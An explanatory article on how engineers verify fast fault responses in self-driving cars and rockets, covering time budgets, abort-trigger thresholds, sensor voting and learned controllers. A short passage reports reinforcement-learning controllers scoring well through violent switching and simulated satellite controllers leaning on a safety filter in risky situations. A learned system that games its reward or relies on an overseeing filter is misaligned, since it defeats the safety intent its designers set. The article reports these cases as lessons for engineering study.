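# Verifying Fast Fault Response in Self-Driving Cars and Launch Vehicles

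## What are fast fault-response systems, and how little time do they have?

A fast fault-response system is the equipment and software in a machine that detect a defect and act on it without waiting for a person. Self-driving cars and launch vehicles, the rockets that carry satellites and crews to orbit, both depend on such systems. Neither machine can just switch off when a part breaks, because a car halfway round a bend still has to steer and a rocket in flight still has to point the right way. Depending on the defect, the right response may be to brake, hand control to a spare computer, shut down an engine, pull a crew capsule clear of its rocket, or destroy the rocket before it can reach a populated area.

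A machine sometimes has minutes to respond to a fault, but often it has less than a second. Nobody can correct a mistake that quickly, so engineers have to establish in advance that the machine will respond correctly.

### Two machines, two loops

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated limits. Cameras, radar, laser scanners, satellite positioning and motion sensors supply measurements, which perception software uses to detect nearby objects and estimate the car's own position. Much of the perception software is machine-learned, whereas rocket flight software is mostly conventional code. Prediction software estimates where other road users will be a few seconds later, and planning software picks a path and a speed. Control software converts the path into commands for the steering, brakes and motor. The sensors then measure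 how the car moved, and the cycle repeats.

Uriagereka, Lattarulo and colleagues (2017), in *Fault Injection method for Safety and Controllability Evaluation of Automated Driving*, used a loop of this kind for a small urban car. Their steering command is a weighted sum of three quantities:

steering = K₁ × (sideways error) + K₂ × (heading error) + K₃ × (curvature of the path)

If the satellite receiver reports the wrong position, the sideways error in the formula will also be wrong, and the controller will steer the car off its line even though its own arithmetic is correct.

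A rocket's main loop is called guidance, navigation and control. Navigation software estimates position, speed and attitude (the direction the vehicle points) from gyroscopes and accelerometers. Guidance software computes the path to orbit. Control software swivels the engine nozzles to turn the vehicle, and the sensors detect the change.

Fault management runs beside this loop. In *Application of Fault Management Theory to the Quantitative Selection of a Launch Vehicle...*, Lo, Breckenridge and Johnson describe it for NASA's Space Launch System, a heavy rocket for crews and cargo. They treat fault management as its own set of control loops. One half of each loop estimates whether something has failed or is about to, and the other half acts to contain the damage. The main engines can detect an impending failure and shut themselves down. If one of the three flight computers fails, the system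 drops it and flies on with the other two. Abort triggers, which are onboard logic for conditions that threaten the crew, send the capsule a recommendation to escape.

Flight termination is a separate function that protects people on the ground by ending the flight of a rocket that endangers them. A safety officer can trigger it by radio or, in an autonomous flight termination system, onboard equipment triggers it after detecting that the flight has broken a preset safety rule.

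### Faults, failures and hazards

Engineers distinguish faults from failures. A fault is a defect or abnormal condition in hardware, software or data that may lead to a failure. A failure is the loss of a function that the system was meant to perform. The guideline part of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), better known as ISO 26262, the international functional-safety standard for cars, treats a component's failure as a fault of the larger system that contains it. For example, a cracked solder joint is a fault in a steering controller. If the controller stops working, the controller has failed, and its failure is a fault in the steering system, which may keep working if there is a second controller.

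A hazard is a potential source of harm, and only some failures create one. ISO's example is a car that makes sudden jerky movements. This hazard becomes a dangerous event when the car is just starting to cross an intersection.

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking that those requirements suit the real world. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* notes that a failure can result from an incorrect specification, so a system can meet its requirements and still fail. For example, a bench test can verify that a spare steering controller takes over within a required 240 milliseconds, but validation is needed to check whether 240 milliseconds is soon enough on the bends the car will meet.

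### The fault-tolerant time interval

ISO 26262 defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event, assuming nothing intervenes. Because this is a minimum, an engineer who has worked out the time for twenty situations has to design for the shortest.

The start of the interval is usually clear, particularly in a test where somebody has introduced the fault on purpose, but the end is less clear. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) reports that current practice relies on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. It could be when the tyre touches the lane marking or when the car is on course to hit something, and these can give quite different intervals for the same fault. The paper proposes scoring the danger from 0 to 100, using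 distance, relative speed, visibility and similar factors, and ending the interval when the score crosses a set threshold. This makes the measurement repeatable, though somebody still has to choose the threshold.

Within the interval, four things have to happen one after another:

detection + decision + actuation + physical effect ≤ fault-tolerant time interval

Detection lasts from the fault until the system registers it. Decision is the choice of a response. Actuation is the time brakes, valves or motors need to carry out the command. Physical effect is the time the vehicle then needs to slow down, settle or get clear. According to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), ISO 26262 asks engineers to divide the interval but gives very little guidance on how, so companies divide it differently. The chip maker Texas Instruments, for instance, tells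 users of one of its microcontrollers to run diagnostic checks often enough that the chip can detect a fault and reach a safe state within the time budget. If a check runs once every 100 milliseconds, detection alone may take 100 milliseconds.

### A time budget for a car

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels 3 metres every 100 milliseconds. The example below shows a car making an emergency stop from that speed after a fault. The stage times are round figures chosen for illustration, and the example assumes braking at 8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road.

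| Stage | Assumed time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100 ms | 3 m |
| Decision | 50 ms | 1.5 m |
| Actuation | 150 ms | 4.5 m |
| Physical effect (braking to a stop) | 3.75 s | 56.25 m |
| Total | 4.05 s | 65.25 m |

Braking takes most of the distance, and better software cannot do much about tyre grip. The first three rows are where the designers have a choice. They look small, but suppose there is a stationary lorry 65.25 metres ahead, so that the car would stop just short of it. If detection takes 100 milliseconds longer, the car starts braking 3 metres later and is still moving at nearly 7 m/s, about 25 km/h, when it reaches the lorry. (The square of the impact speed is twice the deceleration times the missing distance: 2 × 8 × 3 = 48.)

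Steering faults leave less time than braking faults. In *Safety Design of Steering Systems for Autonomous Driving*, Kaihara, Kimura and colleagues (2020) calculated how much time there is when a car's automatic steering fails in a bend. The front wheels swing back to straight ahead, and the car leaves the curve along a tangent. On an expressway bend of 380 metres radius, at 100 km/h, the car begins to depart from its path after 0.14 seconds and reaches the lane marking 0.85 seconds later, so the fault-tolerant interval is 0.99 seconds. The car needs about half a second of that interval to settle once steering returns, which leaves 0.49 seconds to restore the steering.

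Speed alone is a poor guide to how long a fault can last. Of the three cases, the one with the lowest speed leaves the least time. On a bend of 88 metres radius at 50 km/h, the interval is 0.74 seconds and only 240 milliseconds remain after the settling time, because the road curves away from the car much more sharply than in the other two cases.

Kaihara and colleagues met the target with a wide margin. Their spare controller runs the same calculations in step with the main one, and the design detects a fault and switches over in 10 milliseconds or less. This is encouraging for the kind of fault they studied, where electronics can recognise a broken controller almost at once. But it isn't evidence about faults that produce plausible but wrong data, which may take most of the available time to detect.

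Uriagereka and colleagues simulated faults in the satellite position and steering signal of their urban car as it took a city bend at no more than 45 km/h. The car was 1.19 metres wide in a 2.5-metre lane, which left 0.655 metres on either side. The worst-case intervals were 625 milliseconds for faults in the position data and 645 milliseconds for faults in the steering. They also report that the car could tolerate a permanent loss of correct satellite positioning for only 177 milliseconds and remain controllable, in which time it would travel a little over 2 metres at 45 km/h.

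### The same budget on a rocket

In *Commercial Crew Abort System Design Evolution and Validation*, Dawson and Mosley describe the emergency detection system for crewed flights of the Atlas V, a rocket built by their employer, United Launch Alliance. They divide a failure into an initiating event (a valve sticks), an accident condition (the tank pressure rises too far) and an outcome (the vehicle breaks up). Detecting a failure by its effect instead of its cause takes longer, and they write that the lost milliseconds could determine whether the crew is safe.

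Dawson and Mosley's clearest case is the first-stage engine, the RD-180. It can fail "uncontained", meaning that the damage spreads beyond the engine, and the engine and the systems around it burn up very rapidly. Their analysis found that early signs of such failures appear in the turbopumps, which force propellant into the engine, so the detection system monitors pump speed throughout the boost phase. A drop in thrust would also show up in the rocket's acceleration, but later. Dawson and Mosley publish no measured time from pump fault to fire, so the claim that milliseconds count rests on the judgement of people who designed the system.

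Attitude faults leave little time because the pointing error can grow with the square of time. Suppose a nozzle jams to one side and turns the rocket with a constant angular acceleration of 10 degrees per second squared (again an illustrative figure). The error is 1.25 degrees after half a second and 5 degrees after one second. By then the rocket is also rotating, and a correction of equal strength takes just as long to stop the rotation, so the peak error is twice as large. The peak is therefore 2.5 degrees if the correction starts after half a second, and 10 degrees if it starts after a full second. In the car, each extra 100 milliseconds of delay before braking adds the same 3 metres, but in the rocket each extra 100 milliseconds adds more error than the last. A rocket that flies too far out of line with the oncoming air can break apart. Lo and colleagues find that triggers on attitude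 error generally fire before the structure gives way, and that the crew can then usually escape, at least while the capsule still has its launch abort system.

Some parts can fail with too little warning for any useful response. Dawson and Mosley leave the Atlas V's solid rocket motors unmonitored during ascent because no reliable detection method would give enough warning and a burning solid motor cannot be shut down.

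A response can also come too early. If a solid booster breaks loose from the Space Launch System, its flight termination charge destroys it after a delay, which can vary by up to a second either way in a generic system. Lo and colleagues treat the shortest delay as the worst case because it gives the escaping capsule the least time to get away from the fragments.

### Where a person can help, and where not

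Many faults leave time to decide how to respond. If a Space Launch System engine shuts down early in the ascent and the other engines keep burning, the rocket remains stable but cannot reach its intended orbit. The capsule receives a warning, and the crew has between a few seconds and a few minutes to choose the best moment to leave. If two engines shut down, the abort must be immediate. If a single engine shuts down in the middle of the ascent or later, no abort is needed because the capsule can still reach orbit. The time available therefore depends as much on when the fault occurs as on which part failed. Similarly, a car that loses its main steering controller can look for a place to stop if it has a working spare, but if it has lost both, it is leaving its lane.

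People react too slowly to handle the fastest faults, even when they are paying attention. The vocabulary part of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm through the timely reactions of the people involved, who may be the driver, passengers or bystanders. That definition suits a car with somebody at the wheel. In *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving*, 61 participants met unexpected steering torques at speeds of up to 110 km/h, and whether their hands were on the wheel made a significant difference to their recovery. They could handle a sudden torque of 1.7 newton metres with at least one hand on the wheel. A passenger in a driverless car is not holding the wheel, and the car may not have one. Uriagereka and colleagues allow about one second for a driver to take over, based on reports from test cars, and every interval they calculated is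 shorter than that.

A remote operator is less able to respond quickly than a driver in the seat, because the video has to reach the operator, the operator has to understand it, and the command has to travel back. Even with no network delay, a car moving at 30 m/s travels 30 metres during one second of human reaction time, before the brakes begin to act.

Ground controllers face the same time limit. Their delay comes mainly from processing the data, displaying it, and waiting for someone to read it and speak, since a radio signal crosses 300 kilometres in a millisecond. On the Space Launch System, the flight director can tell the crew to abort based on telemetry. This requires two people to act, which is fast enough for a slow failure. When the rocket sends a recommendation for an immediate abort, the capsule's computers start the escape automatically.

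Engineers must therefore decide before launch which conditions call for an immediate abort and which call for a warning. Lo and colleagues point out that if engineers put a condition in the wrong group, the mistake lies in the design and analysis of the triggers.

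## Where is machine learning used in cars and in rockets?

Engineers wrote the rules that trigger an abort on the Space Launch System and chose their limits. The software that recognises cyclists in a self-driving car uses a neural network instead. Its developers gave the network a very large number of examples, and a training program adjusted its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until its answers were good enough. The developers did not choose the individual weights, and nobody can find a definition of "cyclist" by reading them.

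Training normally ends before the software goes into the vehicle. The weights then stay fixed, and the network usually gives the same output for the same input. The main problem in verifying it is therefore unforeseen inputs rather than randomness. Thousands of correct outputs may reveal little about how the network will handle the next input, which may differ from the earlier ones in a way nobody thought to test.

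### Modular and end-to-end cars

In a modular driving system, perception, prediction and planning are separate pieces of software, and each passes a readable result to the next. The perception software, for instance, outputs a list of objects with their positions and speeds. If the car brakes on an empty road, engineers can check whether the list contained an obstacle that wasn't there. But the planner never receives anything the list leaves out, such as a pedestrian's glance over her shoulder before she steps off the kerb.

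An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one network that turns sensor data into a steering command or a path. Developers train the whole network together, so no hand-made list filters the information. But engineers also have no such list to inspect when the car does something strange.

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, uses a design between the two. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) recounts that early developers built separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and notice green lights, and that these collections became unmaintainable as they grew. The company now uses fewer, larger models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design whose parts exchange embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that carry a lot of information but have no fixed meaning for a human reader. The parts also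 produce structured outputs, such as objects and elements of the road layout. During training, corrections pass back through the whole system, so the perception part learns to supply what the path-choosing part needs. Waymo thus trains its system end to end, but it rejects "pure" end-to-end design, which turns pixels into steering commands with nothing in between to inspect.

The structured outputs matter for catching faults. If a lorry appears to jump 20 metres sideways between two camera frames, something is wrong with the data. A few lines of ordinary code could detect the jump, but only if the system outputs a list of objects that includes the lorry.

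Only some of a self-driving car's learned software can respond to a fast fault. Waymo's system has a quick component that combines camera, laser and radar data, and a slower vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, for scenes that need interpretation. If a vehicle is on fire beside an open lane, the slower model can prompt the car to turn round. Waymo reports that such models are too slow for real-time control, so the quick component has to handle anything that leaves the car less than a second to respond. Waymo also trains large "teacher" models that won't fit on a vehicle, then trains compact "student" models to reproduce their behaviour and run in the car. Test results for a teacher are therefore only indirect evidence of how its student will drive.

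Waymo adds a separate validation layer, which checks every path the driving software proposes and blocks those that violate physical constraints or traffic laws or risk a collision. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based and says that it incorporates reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). At least part of the layer is therefore learned, and it needs verifying for the same reasons as the driving software.

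The independence of Waymo's validation layer is hard to judge from outside. In Waymo's 2025 account, the component that generates the car's paths also generates signals for validating them. If the planner and the validation layer depend on the same perception output, a pedestrian missing from that output will be missing from the plan and the check. Waymo doesn't explain in either post how much the planner and the layer share, or how often the layer rejects a path.

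Other developers have chosen differently, according to Waymo. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argues that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems is risky because even the best models still hallucinate and a car on the road cannot reload and try again. Since he is talking about rivals' products, his remarks are a reason to examine their designs but not evidence of how well those designs work. An advocate of end-to-end driving could also reply that Waymo gave up many small modules because human assumptions made them brittle. Waymo's design also doesn't show whether Tesla, Nvidia, Wayve or Mobileye keep a separate safety layer, or what kind.

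### Rockets adapt without learning

The simplest decisions on a rocket follow threshold rules. For example, the software compares a pump's speed with a stored limit and reports a fault if the reading stays beyond the limit for long enough. Before launch, an engineer sets the limit and how long the reading must stay beyond it.

Landing a booster takes far more computation, but this too can work without any training. Trajectory optimisation turns the landing into a mathematical problem that a computer can solve in flight:

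- minimise the fuel burned
- obey the equations of motion
- keep thrust between the engine's minimum and maximum
- reach the pad with zero speed

The onboard computer can solve the problem again as wind pushes the booster off its path. If the software detects that an engine has lost thrust, it can lower the maximum in the third line and look for a new path, though a feasible one may not exist. Engineers wrote down the goal and the limits, so anyone can check a proposed path against them.

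NASA's Space Launch System comes closest to something that sounds like learning. Its flight controller is mostly a classical design, in which engineers calculate beforehand how strongly the rocket should correct its attitude at each stage of the ascent. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, describe an extra component that adjusts this strength in flight. It multiplies the controller's command by a single number, k. In simplified form, k changes according to

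(1/c) × (rate of change of k) = (error term) − (vibration term) − (k − 1)

where c sets how quickly k responds. The error term grows when the rocket responds more sluggishly than the reference model predicts, and it pushes k up. The vibration term grows when the commands contain rapid oscillations, which can mean that the controller is shaking the rocket's flexible structure or the propellant in its tanks, and it pushes k down. The last term pulls k back towards 1, where the classical controller works as if the extra component weren't there. Suppose the error term holds steady at 0.4 and there is no vibration. Then k settles at 1.4, and the steering commands become 40% stronger. In the version that NASA adopted in 2012, k could never fall below 0.5 or rise above 2.

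This controller adapts, but it isn't machine learning in the ordinary sense. Engineers chose its constants rather than training it on examples, and it retains nothing from a disturbance, since k returns to 1 afterward. VanZwieten and colleagues write that a "black box" with many adaptive gains would have been hard to justify on a rocket designed to carry crews, even if it had performed better. Even with one adjustable number, NASA needed additional analysis, because the usual stability analysis assumes a linear controller and this one is nonlinear. NASA also flew the algorithm on an F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket's slow response through more than 100 simulated ascents.

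The component then flew on Artemis I, the rocket's first launch, in November 2022. *NASA flight software for SLS navigates through clean first launch* (Sloss, 2023) reported that early reviews found no hardware or software faults. This is good evidence that the adaptive component does no harm on a normal flight, but much weaker evidence that it would save an abnormal one, because the ascent stayed within what engineers had expected.

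Conventional code also handles engine failures. The IEEE Control Systems Society's *Control of NASA's Space Launch System* (2019) describes software that divides each steering command among the engine nozzles and includes logic for the loss of an engine.

There is no public evidence that any launch vehicle uses a learned controller in its flight-critical loop. The published work on learned rocket control is in simulation. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) cites a controller trained to reduce aerodynamic loads on a simulated rocket during ascent. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) cites learned guidance for lunar and Mars landings, which has also run only in simulation. Rocket companies rarely publish their flight code, so a learned component could exist without outsiders knowing.

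### Learned controllers that have flown in space

Researchers have more room to experiment with spacecraft that are already in orbit. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes how a US Naval Research Laboratory team used a learned controller on 27 May 2025 to move Astrobee, a 30-centimetre cube that flies inside the International Space Station using electric fans. The controller was a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. In the simulator where it was trained, it reached the target position and orientation, to within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees, in about 92% of attempts. That is a respectable result for a slow robot doing low-risk work, but an 8% failure rate would be unacceptable for a rocket.

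Djebko and colleagues at the University of Würzburg ran the first successful test of a learned attitude controller on a satellite on 30 October 2025. Both teams can claim a first because one flew a robot inside a station and the other flew a satellite in open space. The satellite, InnoCube, weighs 4.2 kilograms and turns by speeding up or slowing down small internal wheels. Once a second, the network receives 39 numbers, including the current pointing error and the error one second earlier, and outputs a torque command for each of three wheels. The team trained it entirely in simulation, varying the satellite's mass distribution and sensor noise so that it wouldn't depend on one exact model.

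In the first test, the satellite took 114 seconds to settle within 1 degree of its target on every axis. In December the team commanded the same large turn six times in a row with a retrained network. The satellite took 44 to 96 seconds to settle in orbit, compared with 36 to 38 seconds in simulation. Unlike the simulated wheels, the real ones sometimes failed to respond to commands near zero speed, and they could stay unresponsive for up to 20 seconds after being switched on. The controller coped with both problems, which is encouraging, but the slower settling shows how much the simulator left out. All of these measurements come from the satellite's own gyroscopes, with no star tracker to check them against.

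InnoCube could run the experiment because the satellite can drift safely if the network fails. Djebko and colleagues surrounded the network with a rule-based "Safety Cage" that switches it off if the satellite turns faster than 20 degrees per second, and they limited each experiment to 15 minutes. Once the network is off, the satellite drifts with its controls idle, and solar panels on every long side generate power even while it tumbles. A rocket can't drift in the middle of its ascent while people on the ground work out what happened. It also couldn't wait a second between decisions in a case like the jammed nozzle described earlier, where a one-second delay led to a 10-degree error.

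*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a third test, in which the network was further from the hardware. The network chose which way a small satellite should point, and a separate attitude controller did the turning. The network had to keep a sensor aimed at a target but at least 45 degrees from the Sun. When the Sun came too close to the target, the satellite correctly gave up the target and turned away. Before launch, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight with the attitude-control hardware attached. The processor tests exposed an error in how the software calculated its pointing commands and showed that commands were arriving too often for the satellite to settle between them. Inspecting the network's weights wouldn't have revealed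 either problem, because both were in the software and timing around the network.

### What is there to verify against?

Engineers can derive tests for a threshold rule from the rule itself. If the requirement is to report a fault when pump speed stays below a stated limit for 20 milliseconds, a reviewer can read the code and a tester can feed in readings just above and just below the limit. A network that detects pedestrians has no such limit to test against, because its developers used machine learning to avoid having to define a pedestrian.

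Philip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described the problem early on in IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, saying that with machine learning, "you don't know how to write the requirements." In his example, developers train a car to avoid people by having colleagues in orange safety shirts stand around it. The network might learn to recognise arms and legs, or to recognise orange shirts, and in either case it would pass a test with the same colleagues in the same shirts.

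Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, conclude that two standard methods for checking car software, source code review and exhaustive coverage testing, don't apply to deep neural networks, although ISO 26262 requires both. Coverage testing measures how much of a program the tests have run, which is useful in ordinary code because an unexecuted line may contain an untested decision. But processing a single photograph can run nearly every line of a neural network's code, so full coverage is almost no evidence of what the network will do with the next photograph.

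Engineers using reinforcement learning write a reward function, a formula that scores each action during training, but this doesn't solve the problem. In the Würzburg project, the reward function gave a high score for pointing within about 1 degree of the target. The team later added penalties for turning faster than 10 degrees per second and for abrupt changes in the wheel commands, to stop the network from scoring well by switching violently back and forth. Penalties only discourage behaviour, so they can't enforce a requirement. When the operators introduced the limit of 20 degrees per second, after the first network had been trained, the team couldn't add it by editing a line in the network. They changed the reward and trained for another billion simulated steps.

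The Astrobee results are stronger evidence that a reward function is not a specification. Stewart and colleagues trained two networks with the same structure and the same reward. One was trained on the full range of manoeuvres from the start, and the other on easy manoeuvres first and then harder ones, with some variation in the robot's mass. In the same simulated test, the first succeeded in about 10% of attempts and the second in 92%. This difference could not have been predicted from the reward function alone.

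A US Air Force research programme also got an unexpected result when it trained networks to control simulated satellites alongside a safety filter. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) report in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* that networks that were not penalised when the filter intervened came to depend on it in risky situations. The engineers wanted the networks themselves to behave safely, but had not included this in the reward.

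Written requirements can be wrong too. In 1995 a Conestoga rocket was lost because its designers had the wrong value for the frequency at which its structure bent. The steering system swung back and forth until it ran out of hydraulic fluid. But the frequency was an explicit assumption that a full vibration test on the ground could have checked, though nobody ran one. The assumption that pedestrians wear orange shirts appears in no document, so a verifier has to think of it before testing for it.

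Verifiers can still write requirements for the whole vehicle, such as a maximum turning rate or a minimum distance from the car ahead, and test the vehicle against them. A simple monitor may be able to enforce some of these limits, and mathematical proofs can cover some small networks. For the rest, the training and test data largely take the place of a specification. Koopman wants companies to explain to an independent agency how well their data represent the conditions the car will meet. For fault response, those conditions have to include broken equipment, which rarely appears in data from ordinary driving. If a network is supposed to cope with a camera that freezes halfway round a bend, someone has to add examples of that failure to the data.

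## How does a fault detector decide, and what do its mistakes cost?

A fault detector relies entirely on measurements, which can be wrong, so it can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a response to a fault that isn't there, such as an abort from a healthy rocket. A false negative is a failure to respond to a real fault. Engineers can make either mistake rarer, but doing so usually slows the response or makes the other mistake more common.

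### From a pressure sensor to an abort

Melcher, Cruz and colleagues, in *Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology*, follow one abort trigger from end to end. It detects low pressure in a rocket's propellant system, which can lead to an explosion. NASA developed the method for the Space Launch System but keeps the rocket's real figures confidential, so the example mixes published numbers with fictitious ones. The trigger works in six steps:

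1. Four sensors measure the same pressure. Two electronics units, each serving two sensors, turn the voltages into numbers and send them to all three flight computers.
2. Each computer discards readings that look corrupt. NASA's name for this check is sensor data qualification.
3. The computer combines the remaining readings into one value, in this case by averaging them.
4. It compares the average with a threshold of 25 pounds per square inch (psi). The normal pressure is 40 psi.
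5. It checks whether the average stays below the threshold for a preset time, the persistence period.
6. If so, the computer recommends an abort. At least two of the three computers must be working for the trigger to do its job.

The second and third steps determine how well the trigger works when a sensor breaks. Suppose the computers skipped the second step and averaged every sensor's reading. If one sensor failed and read zero, the average would drop from 40 to 30 psi, which is still above the threshold, so the computers would not recommend an abort. If two sensors read zero, the average would drop to 20 psi and the computers would recommend an abort from a healthy rocket.

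In this design, one broken sensor can't cause a false abort, but a sensor that fails high can hide a real emergency. Suppose the tank is leaking and the true pressure is 20 psi, but one sensor is stuck at its maximum of 60. The average of 20, 20, 20 and 60 is 30 psi, so the computers report nothing. The true pressure would have to fall below 13.3 psi before the average crossed the threshold.

One remedy is voting, in which the computer can take the middle value of the four readings, meaning the average of the second and third highest, instead of averaging all four. The readings 20, 20, 20 and 60 psi then give 20 psi, and the trigger works. But if two sensors are stuck at 60 psi, the middle value is 40 psi and the leak is hidden again.

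Another remedy is sensor data qualification, which in Melcher and colleagues' example rejects readings close to zero or full scale. It would reject both readings of 60 and leave two correct ones. But if two sensors had drifted to a believable 35 psi, it would accept their readings, which would raise the average to 27.5 psi, just enough to hide the leak.

### Where to set the threshold

A lower threshold makes a false abort less likely, because a healthy tank's pressure has further to fall before reaching it. But the detector also takes longer to detect a real leak. If the pressure falls from 40 psi at 10 psi per second, the detector takes 1.5 seconds to detect the leak with a threshold of 25 psi and 2 seconds with a threshold of 20 psi. If the pressure falls one-tenth as fast, the difference grows from half a second to 5 seconds. If the pressure falls to 22 psi and stays there, a detector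 with the 20 psi threshold never detects the leak.

Lo and colleagues make the same point about the Space Launch System's triggers. Many failures push a measurement further and further from normal, so a threshold that reduces false positives often delays detection rather than preventing it. The delay is acceptable if the crew still has time to escape. They suggest monitoring a different quantity, or adding a second one, when healthy and failed behaviour overlap so much that a small change in the threshold trades many false positives for many false negatives.

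Lo and colleagues write that NASA did not favour crew safety so strongly that a rocket carrying people would abort whenever there was doubt. A flight could cost up to a billion dollars, and a needless abort might jeopardise the whole programme. They also note that astronauts have so far accepted high risks. A needless abort is itself dangerous, since the escape motor may fail to fire or the parachutes may fail to open. They write that the right balance is still debated.

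### Waiting for a second and third reading

Electrical noise can push a healthy reading past a threshold for an instant. A persistence count guards against this by requiring several bad readings in a row. Consider an invented detector that takes 50 samples a second during a 480-second ascent, or 24,000 samples in all. Suppose noise pushes one healthy sample in 10,000 past the limit. The expected number of false alarms per flight is:

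- with one bad sample as the trigger: 24,000 × 0.0001 = 2.4
- with three in a row as the trigger: 24,000 × 0.0001³ = 0.000000024

The change reduces false alarms from more than two per flight to one in about 42 million flights. The samples are 20 milliseconds apart, so the third arrives 40 milliseconds after the first, a delay that looks well worth accepting even on a rocket.

The second calculation is valid only if the errors are independent, meaning that one bad sample doesn't make the next more likely to be bad. Real noise often comes in bursts, for instance when an engine shakes a sensor. Suppose that bad samples are as common as before, but each has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The 2.4 bad samples per flight now arrive in about 1.2 bursts, and a quarter of the bursts last at least three samples. That gives 0.3 false alarms per flight, more than 12 million times the earlier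 figure.

The detector can get back below 0.000000024 by requiring 27 bad samples in a row, but this delays its response by 520 milliseconds instead of 40. On the rocket with the jammed nozzle described earlier, the pointing error can pass 1.25 degrees in that time. No number of samples is enough if the sensor is stuck beyond the limit.

Persistence can also delay the detection of real faults by more than the nominal 40 milliseconds. If a fault leaves the reading hovering around the limit, with half the samples on each side, the detector needs two samples on average to get one bad reading, but 14 samples, or 280 milliseconds, to get three in a row, because each normal reading resets the count to zero.

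Engineers therefore need recordings of noise from a vibrating vehicle, since the percentage of bad samples doesn't show whether they come in bursts. Lo and colleagues report that the Space Launch System's triggers generally need a "detection" from one measurement and a "confirmation" from another, so that a single faulty sensor can't cause an abort. This also protects against a burst of noise in one sensor, but less well against vibration that disturbs both.

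### Putting a limit on the error rates

Before NASA can decide whether to use a trigger, it needs to know how likely the trigger is to give false positives and false negatives. A large set of simulations could estimate this, but Melcher and colleagues calculate an upper limit instead, which takes less work. They sort component failures by their effect on the reading. For a low-pressure trigger, a failure that pushes the reading towards zero can cause a false positive, and one that pushes it towards full scale can cause a false negative. A failure that leaves the reading in between might cause either or neither.

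NASA counts each in-between failure twice, as a failure to zero when calculating false positives and as a failure to full scale when calculating false negatives. In the example, each pressure sensor has 10.4 failures to zero and 31.6 in-between failures per million hours. The false-positive calculation uses the sum, 42 failures per million hours, which gives a probability of 7 in a million during a ten-minute ascent. Three-quarters of that figure comes from failures that might do no harm. If this pessimistic total meets the requirement, NASA can skip the more detailed analysis.

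Melcher and colleagues then combined the components in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a wrong decision. They calculated that there would be about one false abort in 1.8 million flights without sensor data qualification. The limit for missed detections was about one in every 2.7 million real low-pressure emergencies.

Nearly all of this risk comes from common-cause failures, in which several supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason. Two flight computers might share a design error, or the same vibration might loosen both their cables. In the example, one computer's hardware has about a 13 in a million chance of failing towards zero during the ascent. If failures were independent, the chance of two particular computers both failing this way would be about 1.6 in ten billion. The common-cause estimate for the same pair is about 700 times higher.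 As with the bursts of noise, multiplying the individual probabilities is valid only if the events are independent.

This also limits how much sensor data qualification can achieve. In the example, it reduces false positives by 10.7% and false negatives by 10.3%, after subtracting the errors that the extra software may introduce. It can remove bad data from the sensors and their electronics, but it doesn't address common-cause failures of computer hardware, which account for about three-quarters of the false-positive risk.

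Even 10% may be too generous. The check in the example rejects only readings near the ends of the scale, but the calculation also counts in-between failures as caught, because the earlier step relabelled them as failures to zero or full scale. That relabelling is a cautious assumption for the trigger, but it overstates what the check can catch. On the other hand, Melcher and colleagues assumed that the qualification software fails as often as the rest of the flight software, which they consider very pessimistic.

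The calculation covers broken components and takes the threshold as given. Its figure of one false abort in 1.8 million flights therefore excludes false aborts caused by noise or by a wrongly set threshold.

### Choosing triggers by the crews they would save

Lo and colleagues measure the value of a trigger by the reduction in the probability of losing the crew. For a single kind of failure, the calculation is roughly:

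benefit = (probability of the failure) × (probability that the trigger detects it) × (probability that the crew then escapes)

They then subtract the risk that the trigger adds, which is the probability of a false abort multiplied by the probability that the abort kills the crew.

They illustrate the method with fictitious figures for three triggers and 1,000 flights on which the same dangerous failure occurs. The first trigger covers 800 of the failures, and the second covers the other 200. Each misses 5% of the failures it covers. The third trigger is a backup that detects later effects of the failures the other two miss. Compared with the first trigger, the second responds 0.5 seconds later and the backup 0.8 seconds later, so the crew has a much lower chance of escape when the warning comes from either of them.

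| Trigger | Failures it could detect | Failures detected | Chance of escape | Crews saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 800 | 760 | 90% | 684 |
| Second | 200 | 190 | 40% | 76 |
| Backup | 50 | 49.5 | 10% | 5 |

The three triggers together save about 765 crews out of 1,000. Of the 235 crews lost, fewer than one is lost because the failure went undetected. In the other cases, a trigger fired correctly but the warning came too late. The system's 99.95% detection rate counts these late warnings as successes. With these figures, making the second trigger faster would save far more crews than making the backup more reliable.

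Adding a trigger makes sense only if it saves crews that the existing triggers would not. Ideally, NASA would start with no triggers, add the most valuable one, recalculate the value of the others and repeat. Lo and colleagues would stop when the next trigger would lose about one healthy flight to a false alarm for every extra crew it saved.

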